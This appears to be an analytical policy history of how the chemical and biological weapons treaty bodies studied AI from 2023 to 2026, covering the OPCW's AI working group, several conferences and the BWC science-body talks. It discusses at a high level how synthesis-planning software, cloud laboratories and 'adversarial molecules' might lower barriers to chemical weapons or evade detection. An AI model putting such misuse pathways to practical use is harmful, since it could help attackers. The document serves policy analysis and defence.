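The organisers followed a "hybrid" design that governments were considering for the real body. Experts from every party would first discuss a subject in a large open meeting, and a smaller group would then study it further. The partnership had rehearsed the open stage online in November 2023 to narrow the questions for Trieste. Both meetings were by invitation only, even though the first represented the open stage. Both also followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

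Peter McGrath of the partnership chaired the meeting, with vice-chairs from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States and Switzerland. The Swiss vice-chair, Cédric Invernizzi, had helped write up the toxic-molecule experiment. Jonathan Forman, who had helped present the work of the OPCW's board to governments in 2018, played the part of science adviser. After three briefings, the participants split into two groups, and both answered the same four questions: how AI could help or harm international cooperation and security.

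They concluded that language models and biological design tools were highly relevant to the treaty. Protein design seemed the most immediate concern, because methods for producing a new drug might also produce a toxin or an infectious protein. But they pointed out that AI produces only digital outputs, and that turning those into a physical substance takes laboratories, production equipment and skilled people. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI.

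Participants were also somewhat reassured that protein design tools did not scale up to systems as complex as viruses, though the Trieste group warned that some of the limits it described might not last. About a year and a half later, the team from Stanford and the Arc Institute reported working viruses whose genomes it had designed with a different kind of AI model.

The participants disagreed about how much to worry. Some thought AI could transform the threat by making biological weapons easier, faster and cheaper to create. Others feared that speculation about AI would distract governments from traditional agents, which might be easier for an attacker to use. They were also divided over regulation, since too much might hamper work that protects people from disease, and tighter control of access might limit cooperation between countries. Participants argued both for opening biological data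 to scrutiny and for protecting it from theft and tampering.

The group listed narrowing the gap between countries with different resources among AI's benefits, and widening that gap among its harms. The participants noticed the apparent contradiction and explained that the discussion of benefits had left out the resources and expertise that AI requires. This is a large omission, because a free model is of limited use to a laboratory without reliable computers or people trained to use them.

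### Why the experts recommended nothing

Participants thought a future science body could make AI a standing agenda item and help produce a primer on it for governments. They generally agreed that a temporary working group, including virologists and people who build AI models, might be useful for examining selected risks and benefits. Although these suggestions closely resemble recommendations, the partnership states that the group "did not attempt to formulate recommendations".

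The purpose was to find out how such a body might operate. The treaty's parties had not asked this one for advice, and near the end of the meeting Forman was still leading a discussion about who the advice was for and how they might use it.

Leaving out recommendations probably also made agreement easier, because the group could record both sides of an argument without having to choose one, as a recommendation usually requires. The partnership judged that the exercise had successfully simulated both the procedure and the deliberations. That seems fair, since a varied group produced a clear account of a difficult subject in two days. But its members had no instructions from their governments and nothing to veto, so the exercise provides little evidence of how the real body would handle a political dispute.

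### The OPCW asks outsiders, then its own board

The OPCW's first step that year was a meeting at its headquarters on 22 and 23 April. Director-General Fernando Arias wanted to hear from scientific experts about the state of AI and its risks and opportunities, according to the OPCW's *Global Conference* (2024), the invitation to the later conference in Morocco. IBM, Google DeepMind, the consulting firm Accenture and academic institutions took part. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a civil society group concerned with existential risks from AI, says the meeting was about AI's effect on verification, analysis and assistance, which are all parts of the OPCW's work.

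The Scientific Advisory Board met five weeks later, and the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) describes what its members heard in much more detail. David Wishart of the University of Alberta presented a model that generates possible new street drugs, so that forensic laboratories can recognise them when they appear. Over the two years after his team built its database of these drugs, more than 90% of the new drugs that laboratories identified were already in it. He thought the approach could also work for new chemical weapons.

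This is better evidence than the 2021 experiment provided that a program can generate molecules people will actually make. However, the model had generated millions of structures, so the database could contain nearly all the right answers along with a vast number of wrong ones. That is acceptable for a laboratory trying to identify a sample, but much less helpful to someone deciding what to make.

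Bartosz Grzybowski, who works at research institutes in Poland and South Korea, spoke about misuse more directly. He told the board that an algorithm had taken 15 minutes to find all the possible ways to make a dangerous synthetic opioid. The methods involved about 350 chemicals, of which the United States regulated only 13. The finding resembles the older Northwestern University work on unregulated ingredients. Grzybowski's group had also worked out a chemical fingerprint for each method, which might help investigators trace where a batch came from.

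He insisted that chemists must still check AI's answers by experiment. He explained that programs learn poorly from published chemistry because scientists seldom report failed reactions. The board similarly stressed that someone with a predicted molecule or production method still needs expertise and materials. It wanted the OPCW to explain these limits better to governments and chemists.

It then recommended that Arias set up a temporary working group on AI. This reversed its priorities of February 2023, when it had proposed a group on chemicals that act on the central nervous system. That group was now only among those that should "continue to be considered". The members advised Arias to draft the AI group's questions carefully, ideally after a workshop, because AI was affecting so many sciences at once. They also suggested borrowing AI specialists for short periods, so the OPCW would not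 have to create a permanent post for each new technology.

The OPCW circulated the board's report on 4 July. Arias set up the group, which began work in January 2025 and published its findings in March 2026.

On the same day in July, the OPCW announced a research competition on AI. It offered up to €65,000 to each of four teams, or €260,000 in all, with money from the European Union and Britain. The competition covered only AI as a tool for the organisation. The winning projects dealt with identifying chemicals and tracing their origin, according to the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025).

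### Alarm and reassurance in Berlin

The German foreign ministry held a conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction on 28 June 2024, covering biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The ministry's *Rethinking Arms Control* (2024), published that day, put attendance at 190 experts, although Germany later told the OPCW's Executive Council that it had welcomed "up to 160" people. The ministry thought AI could dangerously lower the technical barrier to developing biological or chemical agents, especially when combined with other technologies such as synthetic biology. It was also concerned about AI in the command of nuclear forces.

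Arias's keynote speech was much gloomier than the OPCW's usual language about AI. He called AI "perhaps the most worrying, challenging factor" among the new technologies (Stickings, 2024, *Morocco to host talks on 'worrying' prospect of AI chemical weapons*). He said that nobody would be able to neutralise its risks completely, and that it "adds more lethality to existing weapons".

That last claim went beyond the best-known evidence, because the toxic-molecule experiment had produced only untested predictions. Arias also mentioned precision, so he may have been thinking of better targeting.

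The panel on chemical weapons was less alarmed. Its three members were Marc-Michael Blum, who had argued in 2022 that there was no chemical killer AI yet, Stefan Mogl of Spiez Laboratory, and Gisbert Schneider, who works on computer-aided drug design at ETH Zurich. According to Germany's summary for the Executive Council (2024), they thought that states in particular might see a strategic advantage in using AI to develop chemical weapons, while the costs and hazards were still high for other groups.

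The panel's view fits the evidence of the time better than Arias's speech does. It also implies a harder problem for the OPCW, because companies' restrictions on their models would do little to stop a government that trained its own.

AI's usefulness received less attention in Berlin. The panel considered potential advantages as well as risks, but Germany's summary lists none of the advantages. Günter Sautter, the German official responsible for arms control, was more interested in possible restrictions. He wanted to look at how export controls might need to change, and suggested that the world might have to "readjust the line" between scientific freedom and scientific responsibility.

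Germany raised AI at the Executive Council in July under "Any Other Business", which covers matters not listed elsewhere on the agenda, and the European Union also made a statement on it. In October, Germany (2024) told the council that governments needed a "sober, science-based evaluation" and an open discussion of how to reduce the threat of misuse.

### Rabat

The largest of these meetings took place in Rabat from 22 to 24 October. The OPCW and Morocco organised it, with support from six other countries, including China, France, Germany and Britain. Germany contributed €65,000. About 200 people attended, including delegates from 46 member states, according to the OPCW (2024). That is roughly a quarter of the organisation's membership, but the invitation limited each state to two places and asked participants to cover their own expenses.

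In its invitation, the OPCW warned that misuse of AI could lead to new toxic substances that might evade "existing equipment or the relevant regulations", and to cyberattacks on chemical plants. The general purpose criterion would still cover such substances, but detectors and customs officers might miss them. The OPCW did not mention chatbots in the invitation, although they had probably done more than anything else to create demand for such a conference.

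The planned discussions leaned towards useful applications. Only two of the nine topics in the provisional programme were mainly about hostile acts. One covered chemical terrorism and illicit transfers, and the other covered cybersecurity at plants. Other topics included inspection methods, the detection of hazardous chemicals, plant safety and supply chains. International cooperation had its own topic, which seems to have left a strong impression. A year later, the OPCW recorded that the Rabat conference had examined both opportunities and risks, but the points it singled out were that every region should have access to AI's benefits and that AI could help developing countries carry out the treaty.

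Access therefore mattered at the chemical treaty too, even though governments were not negotiating a text. The planned outcomes were a better understanding of AI and published proceedings, so governments with different priorities could easily take part, but none had to commit to anything.

OPCW slides on the year's events list a broader range of potential risks than the invitation. They include faster access to information, lower technical barriers and disguised purchases, as well as the design of hazardous chemicals. By then, the organisation was at least considering the risk that AI could help beginners as well as chemists.

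### The night of 12 December

The BWC Working Group opened its fifth session in Geneva on 2 December 2024, with more optimism than usual. Its chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, warned delegates that the treaty could be "overshadowed by more agile actors", according to the Council on Strategic Risks' *Derailment of the Fifth Working Group* (2025).

CBW Events' *Fifth Session, fourth day* (2024) describes Meyer's plan to get the science body started. A special conference of the parties would adopt the body together with the mechanism for international cooperation, which he expected to encourage progress on the harder subject of compliance and verification. At the end of the first week he circulated a proposal that gave both mechanisms provisional mandates, which would have let governments start using them before settling every detail.

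In the second week he spent much of his time in private talks with delegations, while France's ambassador, Camille Petit, chaired a plenary on the science body in his place (CBW Events' *Discussion of the S&T mechanism and ongoing bilateral consultations* (2024)). On 5 December the International Science Council held a side event about connecting science with policy under the treaty, with speakers from universities, research institutes and a pharmaceutical company.

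The consultations stopped on the night of Thursday 12 December. The Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute, blames a single state, which it says undermined the whole year's progress that evening. One state could do this because the Working Group decides by consensus. On Friday Meyer gave a speech that CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) described, "with some certainty", as the most furious its reporter had seen in international diplomacy.

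AI probably did not cause the breakdown, which affected the whole package. But the breakdown left the BWC without a science body to host the working group on AI that the Trieste participants had favoured. The OPCW's AI working group started work 19 days after the Geneva session closed.

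## 2025–2026: the chemical weapons inquiry into AI

The OPCW's temporary working group on AI had from 1 January to 31 December 2025 to work out what AI means for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW published the group's 120-page final report in March 2026. Three years earlier, the Scientific Advisory Board had covered all of computing in chemistry in 23 paragraphs. Of the group's 16 recommendations, four are mainly about people misusing AI and eight are about how the OPCW could use it.

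### Fifteen people and 26 talks

The group had 15 members from 14 countries, including three members of the Scientific Advisory Board. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the consulting firm Accenture chaired it, and Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco was her deputy. Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind led the work on making chemicals, and another member worked for Chemical.AI, a chemistry software company. The OPCW therefore got advice from people who know the tools well, but some of their employers have a stake in how strictly access to such tools is controlled.

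The full group met in The Hague in April and September and in Shanghai in June, and members talked online every two weeks for most of the year. The European Union and the United States helped pay for the work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting.

Members heard 26 presentations: 13 from invited experts, ten from fellow members and three from OPCW staff. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025), Carolyn Browne, the organisation's Director of Verification, said in April that there were already problems apart from AI. She said almost a third of the treaty's parties still had no national legislation to enforce it, which had led to significant underreporting, particularly by countries with sizeable chemical industries. She added that AI and synthetic biology might make chemical warfare agents easier to produce, possibly in quantities too small for a state to have to declare,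 and that inspections based on lists of chemicals might stop being effective. Her staff had begun to consider a more risk-based system, but governments did not agree on how to define risk.

Inspectors probably miss far more today because of underreporting than because of AI. There are no global conferences on underreporting, perhaps because it is a less interesting problem.

The Director-General's instructions listed six technical areas, which the group divided among four subgroups. Kuiper's subgroup studied automated laboratories and software that plans how to make a chemical. Roy Forbes's subgroup studied data and the OPCW's own AI systems. Keunhong Jeong's studied how to predict chemical properties and detect chemicals, and Günter Povoden's studied simulation and training. Most of the findings on misuse come from Kuiper's and Jeong's subgroups, but the whole group had to reach consensus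 on them.

### Software that plans a synthesis

Chemists usually plan how to make a molecule by working backwards, a method called retrosynthesis. They identify simpler molecules that would combine to form it, then work out how to get each of those, and stop when they reach chemicals they can buy. The number of possible routes grows quickly with each step. Five options at each of four steps give 625 routes, most of them bad. Programs trained on databases of past reactions can propose the more promising routes, and some also suggest suitable reaction conditions.

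Kuiper's subgroup thought this mattered because the need for tacit knowledge used to be a large part of what kept people from making highly toxic chemicals. Planning software now reduces the expertise and time a person needs to find a workable synthesis route. Some vendors do little or nothing to check who their users are, and other programs are free to download and run at home.

The software may not add much for the traditional agents. Marc-Michael Blum argued in 2022 that ways of making them are known and partly published. The software is more worrying if it can find a way around the controls, for instance by starting from unregulated chemicals.

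Jeong's subgroup was concerned that someone could use programs that predict toxicity to screen large numbers of molecules without laboratory work that might attract attention. The subgroup thought it was becoming more feasible for people with little formal training in chemistry to pick out toxic candidates this way. It also cited a 2018 study in which software achieved an average balanced accuracy of 87% across nine toxicity tests, while the average reproducibility of the animal tests was 81%.

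These figures make the software look better than the animals. Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for toxic chemicals and one for harmless ones. But researchers can measure it only on chemicals already tested, so it does not settle the earlier doubts about unfamiliar molecules. False alarms also remain a problem when toxic chemicals are rare.

### Laboratories that the user never enters

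Cloud laboratories, robotic facilities that carry out experiments for customers over the internet, had already come up at Spiez in 2018. A RAND paper that the group cited identified 15 organisations that operate such laboratories.

In a self-driving laboratory, software decides which experiment to run next, whether or not the laboratory is open to remote customers. The software chooses a set of conditions, robots run the reaction, sensors measure the result, and the software uses the measurement to choose the next conditions. The reactor that Richard Bourne described to the OPCW's workshop in 2022 was an early example. By 2025 the group saw a shift from one-off research machines towards standard modules that laboratories could combine and reuse. Most automated laboratories were still in advanced research centres, and the group accepted that cost, intellectual property and safety concerns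 made their future hard to predict.

These laboratories could matter more to a would-be attacker than planning software, because even someone with a perfect plan has to do the chemistry. A robot would replace some of the practical skill, and the user would not have to touch anything poisonous. The group wrote that planning software and remote laboratories could together, "in principle", let someone design and make complex molecules without handling the ingredients. It added that AI agents, programs that pursue a goal for long periods with little supervision, could already coordinate several stages of the work.

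The signs of a weapons programme would change too. Authorities have traditionally watched for purchases of particular chemicals and equipment, but a cloud laboratory's customer need not buy either because the provider already has both. The evidence would be in user accounts and records of submitted jobs, possibly held by a company in another country. The group concluded that controls on access, logging and job submission would become a more important complement to inspections.

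A good reason to worry less about cloud laboratories is that each has an operator who owns the machines, supplies or receives the chemicals and can read every instruction. A criminal who rents one has to get a suspicious job past a company that stands to lose its business, an obstacle that does not exist in a privately rented room. The group touched on this only briefly, noting that digital records might make experiments more transparent, depending on how people designed and ran the system. There are 15 known operators, few enough for the OPCW to telephone them all.

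This reassurance does not apply to a self-driving laboratory that a government or a company owns and uses for itself, since no outsider would see the jobs it runs. The group cited no case of anyone using either kind of laboratory to work on a chemical weapon.

### The barriers that remain

The group described the remaining obstacles more fully after its Shanghai meeting than in its final report. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025), Kuiper's subgroup pointed out that retrosynthesis software is useless to someone who does not know which molecule to make. Other programs can propose variants of known agents, but they tend to produce "large, nebulous structure sets" in which the real threats are extremely hard to pick out.

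The subgroup also reviewed several publicly available planning programs. These typically led users to methods that chemists had already published. Finding a new way to make a complex molecule required more sophisticated software, and judging whether the proposed method would work still required "deep human expertise".

Even with a good method, only experiments can show whether the product has the predicted properties. The subgroup called this testing a critical bottleneck and suggested that it might be a useful point for monitoring people. An attacker can design molecules in private, but has to obtain materials and do laboratory work to find out whether any of them would work as a weapon.

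In June 2025, the group thought that software could shorten an expert's search but not replace the expert. Critics of the toxic-molecule experiment had made a similar point three years earlier. The final report puts more weight on the risk that the need for expertise will no longer be a barrier. Its passage on tacit knowledge begins with the word "Historically", and the group goes on to say that AI may open sophisticated chemistry to people with limited technical backgrounds.

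Both positions are defensible, since one describes the tools of mid-2025 and the other a trend. But the group's evidence for the trend came mostly from review articles about what automation was doing or might do to skilled work. The group had no experiment that compared beginners making chemicals with and without AI, so it could not estimate how far the barrier had fallen. In the biology trial, few of the 153 novices finished even with AI, which is a reason for caution here.

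### Sorting the 16 recommendations

By their main purpose, the recommendations divide as follows.

| Main purpose | What the group recommended | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of AI | Monitor automated laboratories; list and contact vendors of planning software; form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and journals; develop indicators of misuse | 4 |
| The OPCW's own use of AI | Process declarations; find other uses in verification; improve chemical detection; hire AI specialists; train staff with virtual reality; simulate chemical plants; build a secure chatbot; map chemicals related to known agents | 8 |
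| General awareness | Keep monitoring AI; strengthen links with outside organisations | 2 |
| Help for member states | Run a training programme; pair countries that are advanced in AI with those that are not | 2 |

The mapping of chemicals is meant to prepare the OPCW for new threats, so it could be counted under misuse instead, which would make the count five to seven. The training programme also partly concerns misuse, since it would teach officials to recognise it.

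The group's recommendations on the chatbot are more specific than those on misuse. It said what the chatbot should do, where it should run and who should use it. On misuse, it asked the OPCW to monitor, keep a list, build relationships and hold workshops. This is partly because Fernando Arias, the Director-General, had asked in the terms of reference for a survey of six technical fields, at least three of which are chiefly about inspection, data and training.

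The OPCW also needs better software. About 90 states send it declarations, in six languages, and nearly a third of them use formats that its computers cannot readily process. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Some are handwritten, and staff have to type in the non-standard ones. The group proposed a system that would turn the documents into searchable data, with an expert checking each record before it counts as complete. It recommended starting with a small pilot.

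Such a system would make it easier to notice when one country has declared an export of a controlled chemical but the buyer has not declared the import. The mismatch could be a clerical error or a diversion. Inspectors currently lack the structured data to look for such patterns efficiently. The system could do little about undeclared factories.

### Detection, and how to fool it

The AI Research Challenge, a competition the OPCW launched in 2024, is part of this practical work. The group expected the four projects to show how far inspectors could trust data predicted by a computer rather than measured.

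Inspectors identify an unknown chemical largely by its spectrum, the pattern it produces in an instrument, which they compare with a library of known patterns. If the library has no match, the usual analysis can go no further. Software can predict the spectra of molecules that no one has made, and so fill gaps in the library before a new poison is found. The group wanted OPCW-designated laboratories to check these predictions against reference samples, which is essential if the predictions are going to be used to accuse a government.

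Jeong's subgroup also noted that an attacker who knew how the inspectors' detection software worked could try to design a poisonous molecule that the software would classify as harmless. The subgroup called these "adversarial molecules". The risk exists only because organisations like the OPCW are adopting AI, and it grows as they rely on it more. One defence is to combine instruments that measure different properties, because a molecule that fools one will probably not fool the others in the same way.

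### Looking for suspicious users

The group recommended that the OPCW draw up a list of indicators to help national authorities recognise deliberate or accidental misuse of AI. The first four it suggested were making or acquiring toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason, unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms, anonymous access for sensitive queries, and the rapid development of new precursors. It wanted to develop the list in workshops with national experts and keep updating it.

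An inspector at a factory gate could see only one or two of these indicators. The rest are in the records of software companies, and national authorities would need the companies' cooperation or a legal power to see those records.

There is also the problem that most people with unusual queries are innocent. Suppose a platform has 50,000 legitimate users and five hostile ones, and an indicator flags 80% of the hostile users and 1% of the others. It flags 4 hostile users and 500 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it picks out is a threat. If the company requires a second indicator with the same error rates, and the two are independent, about 3 hostile users and 5 legitimate ones remain:

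5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2 and 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5

An investigator could easily look into eight people. In practice, though, the indicators would not be independent. For example, a toxicologist at a defence laboratory may have good reasons to ask about dangerous chemicals, work on new ones and hide her identity, so she would trigger several indicators at once. Combining indicators would still help, but by less than this calculation suggests.

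The group recommended that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of vendors of planning software, paying special attention to products that anyone can use without verification. The OPCW would tell these vendors about the treaty and the risks, and encourage them to control access. The group's examples of good practice were checking a customer's identity and purpose, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The group took these ideas largely from proposals for biological tools and laboratory services.

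A vendor that runs its software on its own servers can do all of this, but the developers of a free program cannot, because people who download it can use it without anyone keeping a record and can remove any filter they dislike. The group wanted open-source tools to get particular attention, but contacting their developers after release would make little difference. That may be the best argument for its recommendation to work with journals and research communities, which hear about new models early.

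At the April meeting, Teodoro Laino of IBM had suggested ethical review for powerful chemistry models, along with coordinated disclosure like that used in computer security, where researchers report a dangerous flaw to the people responsible before making it public. None of the 16 recommendations specifically calls for this.

### Mapping chemicals that are not on the lists

The group recommended that the OPCW itself explore using AI to map chemicals closely related to known warfare agents, which is probably its most contentious proposal. It believed that thousands of these molecules might be similarly lethal but outside current controls. It also suggested using planning software to find "blind spots" in verification by looking for new ways to make known agents from ingredients that are not on the treaty's schedules.

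Governments added four entries to the most restrictive schedule in 2020, and little public information is available yet about the substances they cover. The OPCW needs to know the properties of these substances to choose detectors and protective equipment, and predictions would be better than no data. Bartosz Grzybowski, who had told the board in 2024 how few of the ingredients for one dangerous opioid were regulated, also spoke to the working group in Shanghai. If software can find such gaps in regulation, it is better that the inspectors find them first.

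However, the finished map would be extremely useful to an attacker. It would list lethal chemicals that detectors do not recognise, with ways to make them from unregulated ingredients, and stealing it would take much less work than producing it. The group wanted the OPCW's AI systems for handling sensitive state information to run on computers isolated from outside networks, which is a sensible precaution for this work too. But the recommendation does not specify who should see the results.

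Keeping the gaps secret would also create a problem, because the OPCW cannot close one without telling at least some of the governments responsible for the schedules, customs checks and national controls. A secret shared with all 193 members is unlikely to last, and if the OPCW tells only a few, the others will want to know why. It could perhaps share broad warnings about types of ingredient and withhold the methods, though a careful reader could work out where the gap was even from a change to the schedules.

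The map might also be less informative than its supporters hope. Kuiper's subgroup had warned in June that generators produce huge sets of candidates and that most organisations lack the resources to check them. This applies to the OPCW as much as to an attacker. Confirming a prediction would require making and testing the chemical, which an organisation that exists to get rid of chemical weapons should be very reluctant to do. The group seems to have been cautious about this, since it asked the OPCW only to "explore the utility" of such tools.

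### No mandate to govern AI

The group stated that the OPCW "does not have a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of AI". This follows from the treaty, which authorises the organisation to check declarations and inspect sites but gives it no authority over software.

The group thought the OPCW was well placed to contribute to certification standards meant to prevent misuse of AI in chemistry, and that it should join international discussions where chemical, biological and nuclear risks come up. It conceded that the OPCW could not expect "a seat at every table". The plan depends entirely on persuasion, since a vendor could decline the OPCW's advice without breaking any rule, unless its own government had made one.

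Governments could give the OPCW a larger role, but the group did not address whether they should. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Hotchkiss and Mousannif on the group's work, describes its analysis as "policy-neutral" and leaves political considerations to the Director-General and the member states. Peter Hotchkiss is the secretary of the Scientific Advisory Board, so this was presumably the official position as well as the group's preference.

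In Shanghai, Jeong's subgroup had proposed a permanent AI unit under the board, ethical guidelines for AI in chemical security and systems to monitor dual-use applications. The group left the permanent unit out of its final recommendations and instead recommended continued monitoring, which could take the form of periodic assessments by staff, meetings of experts or small groups of board members. This is cheaper and easier for governments to accept, but it leaves the OPCW without anyone whose main job is to track misuse of AI. The AI specialists the group wanted the OPCW to hire would mostly build and run the OPCW's own systems.

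### Frontier models in the background

The group's final report mentions frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), the AI safety summits, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped to fund the laboratory trial with novices. According to the group, the Forum's main concern in this field is that frontier models may make chemical weapons easier to design.

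Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind also spoke to members in April about the newer "thinking" models and her team's safety work. In June, Kuiper described the main language models and advised members on how to use them. He said that prices had become more competitive and that models invented fewer facts than before, but told members to check the sources of any answer. He also noted that people could download some of the models and use them offline, where a company's filters and records would no longer apply.

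The group's findings on misuse include no test of a frontier model and do not draw on the ratings that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to give their models in 2025. When the group discussed misuse in detail, it usually focused on specialised chemical software and automated laboratories. It described language models mainly as tools that could translate, summarise and search documents for OPCW staff.

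The terms of reference encouraged this, since none of the six technical areas was general-purpose AI. A panel of 15 people with other jobs could hardly have run a safe and meaningful test on its own, but it could have asked the companies for their chemical results and compared them. That would have been valuable because little evidence about chemical uplift is public.

Members used a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to help write the report. They worked with it for several months to combine contributions and keep drafts consistent, and called the relationship "genuinely collaborative rather than hierarchical". They said that people had reviewed the output and made the final decisions. There was nothing improper in this, and it gave members practical experience of what such a model can do. But diplomats in The Hague most needed someone to examine how a similar model responds to chemical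 questions.

### From the report to the November conference

The group's terms of reference required the Scientific Advisory Board to consider its findings and advise the Director-General, so the recommendations did not take effect on publication. The Board and the Director-General also had to review the group's work and decide whether the group should continue beyond 2025. Many of the group's proposals on misuse, such as a list of vendors or a workshop on indicators, are cheap enough for a Director-General to start without a new treaty rule. Hiring data scientists and building a new system for declarations cost much more, so the governments that approve the budget have a say.

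When those governments met for their annual conference in November 2026, Dallafior had replaced Arias as Director-General and was in her first months in the job. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero said that AI could help inspectors and legitimate chemists, but might also affect what kinds of chemical threat governments face and how common they are. Britain wanted the OPCW to anticipate these changes instead of reacting to them.

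Britain called the 2028 review conference an opportunity for "substantial reform" of verification. Until then, it wanted governments to keep the staff's expertise and the inspectors' tools up to date with technology. This is consistent with the working group's advice on hiring and detection, but the speech did not mention the group or endorse any of its recommendations. Nor did it propose giving the OPCW authority over AI models.

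Most of the speech was about the current use of chemical weapons, which a government can reasonably think deserves more of a conference's time than AI that might help someone make them. Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the treaty and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine. It also expressed concern about allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan and offered more money for the work in Syria. None of the new contributions it announced was specifically for AI.

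Britain welcomed the Executive Council's unanimous support for a revised 2027 budget, which would pay for 241 industry inspections, up from the 210 approved for 2026. It also welcomed the Council's support for a decision to strengthen the OPCW's ability to analyse toxins from living things.

The decision on toxins gives some idea of how long the organisation can take to act on scientific advice. An earlier temporary working group on the analysis of such toxins published its report in April 2023, about three and a half years before the November 2026 conference. If the decision grew out of that report, and if the advice on AI takes as long, governments would make a comparable decision about AI in the autumn of 2029, after the review conference that Britain wants them to prepare for.

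## 2025–2026: the biological weapons talks on a science body and on AI verification

While the OPCW's working group was writing its report on AI, delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) were still negotiating the terms on which their treaty might get scientific advisers. They are supposed to finish in December 2026. In September 2025, during the talks, President Donald Trump proposed using AI to check whether countries obey the treaty, a task no organization is currently responsible for.

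### From a rolling text to a coloured one

The BWC Working Group held no formal session for eight months after the breakdown of December 2024. Its sixth session, from 11 to 22 August 2025, returned to the same seven topics, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Delegates received a "rolling text" that combined the work of the diplomats leading on each topic. On 1 October the chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, issued a full draft of the group's final report.

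The seventh session, in December 2025, ended without agreement on that draft. Meyer then announced an eighth session for February 2026, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records. The week came out of the August session, so delegates got an earlier meeting but no extra time.

Delegates now work from a colour-coded document. They have agreed to the green text in a formal meeting and to the yellow text only in informal talks, and the rest is still in dispute. About 60% of the text was green or yellow when the February session opened and 75% when it closed, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). After the ninth session, in August 2026, the share was 93.5%.

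The tenth session is the last the group's mandate allows. UNODA lists it for 7 to 11 December 2026, so its outcome is pending. The treaty's parties will then hold their annual meeting from 14 to 16 December and set the dates of the 2027 review conference.

### A science body in three parts

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), Meyer's text of 1 October, sets out the design of the science advisory mechanism. Delegates changed parts of the design in 2026 but kept its basic structure, which is close to the "hybrid" that scientists rehearsed in Trieste.

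| Part | Who sits on it | Who picks them | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each party that wants to take part | Each government names its own | Four days a year |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts | Governments nominate, and the review conference appoints | Two meetings of three days a year |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts on one narrow subject, including outsiders | The group's chair proposes names, and governments can object | As needed |

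The large Review Group would discuss a subject and write a general review of it. The Reporting Committee would then study the same subject and produce findings and recommendations. Members of both would serve as individuals, normally for three-year terms. They would have to adopt reports by consensus but could include minority views, so a dissenting expert would not necessarily block a report. The body could advise governments but could not make decisions.

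In the October 2025 draft, the review conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and governments could assign narrower topics at their annual meetings. By August 2026, the draft instead had the Review Group take topics from the review conference, plus any others that the parties approved. On the last day of the August session, delegates agreed on the main paragraph about topics.

Delegates found it harder to agree on temporary groups. Under the 2025 draft, the chair of the science body could propose one in writing, and it would go ahead unless a government objected. In February some delegates wanted only a review conference to be able to create these groups, while others worried that waiting five years for a conference would leave the experts unable to respond to events. They did agree that a group should normally get 60 days' notice before it meets, or less if its members are willing.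 In August they approved wording under which such groups "may be established for a specific time". CBW Events does not record who would decide whether to create one.

The Director-General of the OPCW, which implements the chemical treaty, set up a working group on AI because his advisers recommended it. By contrast, the 2025 draft would have let any one of the BWC's 189 parties stop a similar group by objecting in reply to a letter.

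### AI in the chair's speech and not in the draft

The October 2025 draft does not name AI in its recommended measures or in the science body's terms of reference. Its closest reference is a recommendation that governments watch "emerging and converging technologies". CBW Events reports no proposal to add AI in 2026. The omission matters less because the terms of reference cover any scientific development relevant to the treaty, and a list of technologies would soon be out of date. Governments could assign AI as a topic without amending the terms, but they would have to agree to do so.

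Meyer raised AI when he opened the August 2026 session. He said that recent reports of AI-designed viruses showed that "the convergence of AI and biology is creating new security challenges", along with important opportunities for science and medicine. He worried that these abilities might advance faster than governments' capacity to understand and govern them, and told delegates that closing that gap was "precisely why our work here matters". The best-known viruses of this kind infect only bacteria, but he was right that the treaty has no body of its own to advise delegates on how reassuring that is.

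Meyer used AI as a reason to hurry, but the debate that followed was about other matters, and no delegation seems to have treated AI as a subject for negotiation. According to the United Nations transcript, an unofficial record generated by software, Meyer asked delegates to turn the first yellow paragraph green, and Iran wanted it to stay yellow. Meyer complained that he had heard Iran's position before, and its delegate replied that "repetition is part of our business as a diplomat". Governments had submitted only one working paper by then, also from Iran, about attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

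Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist, wants AI to be the new body's first topic. There is a good case for this. Most of the evidence on what AI models can do in biology comes from the companies that sell them, and many governments have nobody who can judge it. A committee of 25 could at least compare the companies' claims and explain to all the parties what a rating such as "High" means. AI would also suit the body's terms of reference, which ask for advice on benefits as well as risks, and scientists have already rehearsed the subject in Trieste.

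But governments could easily disagree about AI, and a new body that cannot agree on its first report may not get a second chance. A narrower question would be safer, such as which steps between a computer-generated design and a working virus still need a skilled person. The answer depends mostly on evidence and would be useful to health ministries as well as defence ministries.

The body would take time to give advice on any topic. If the review conference creates it in late 2027, governments would have about 60 days to name their experts, the Review Group would meet in early 2028, and the committee would hold its two meetings after that. Its first findings would probably reach governments around December 2028, by which time any AI model that outsiders had tested carefully would be out of date. Meyer warned in August that without temporary arrangements, the parties might adopt the recommendations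 in 2027 and then have to wait until the following review conference, in 2032, to carry them out.

### Who hears from the experts, and how often

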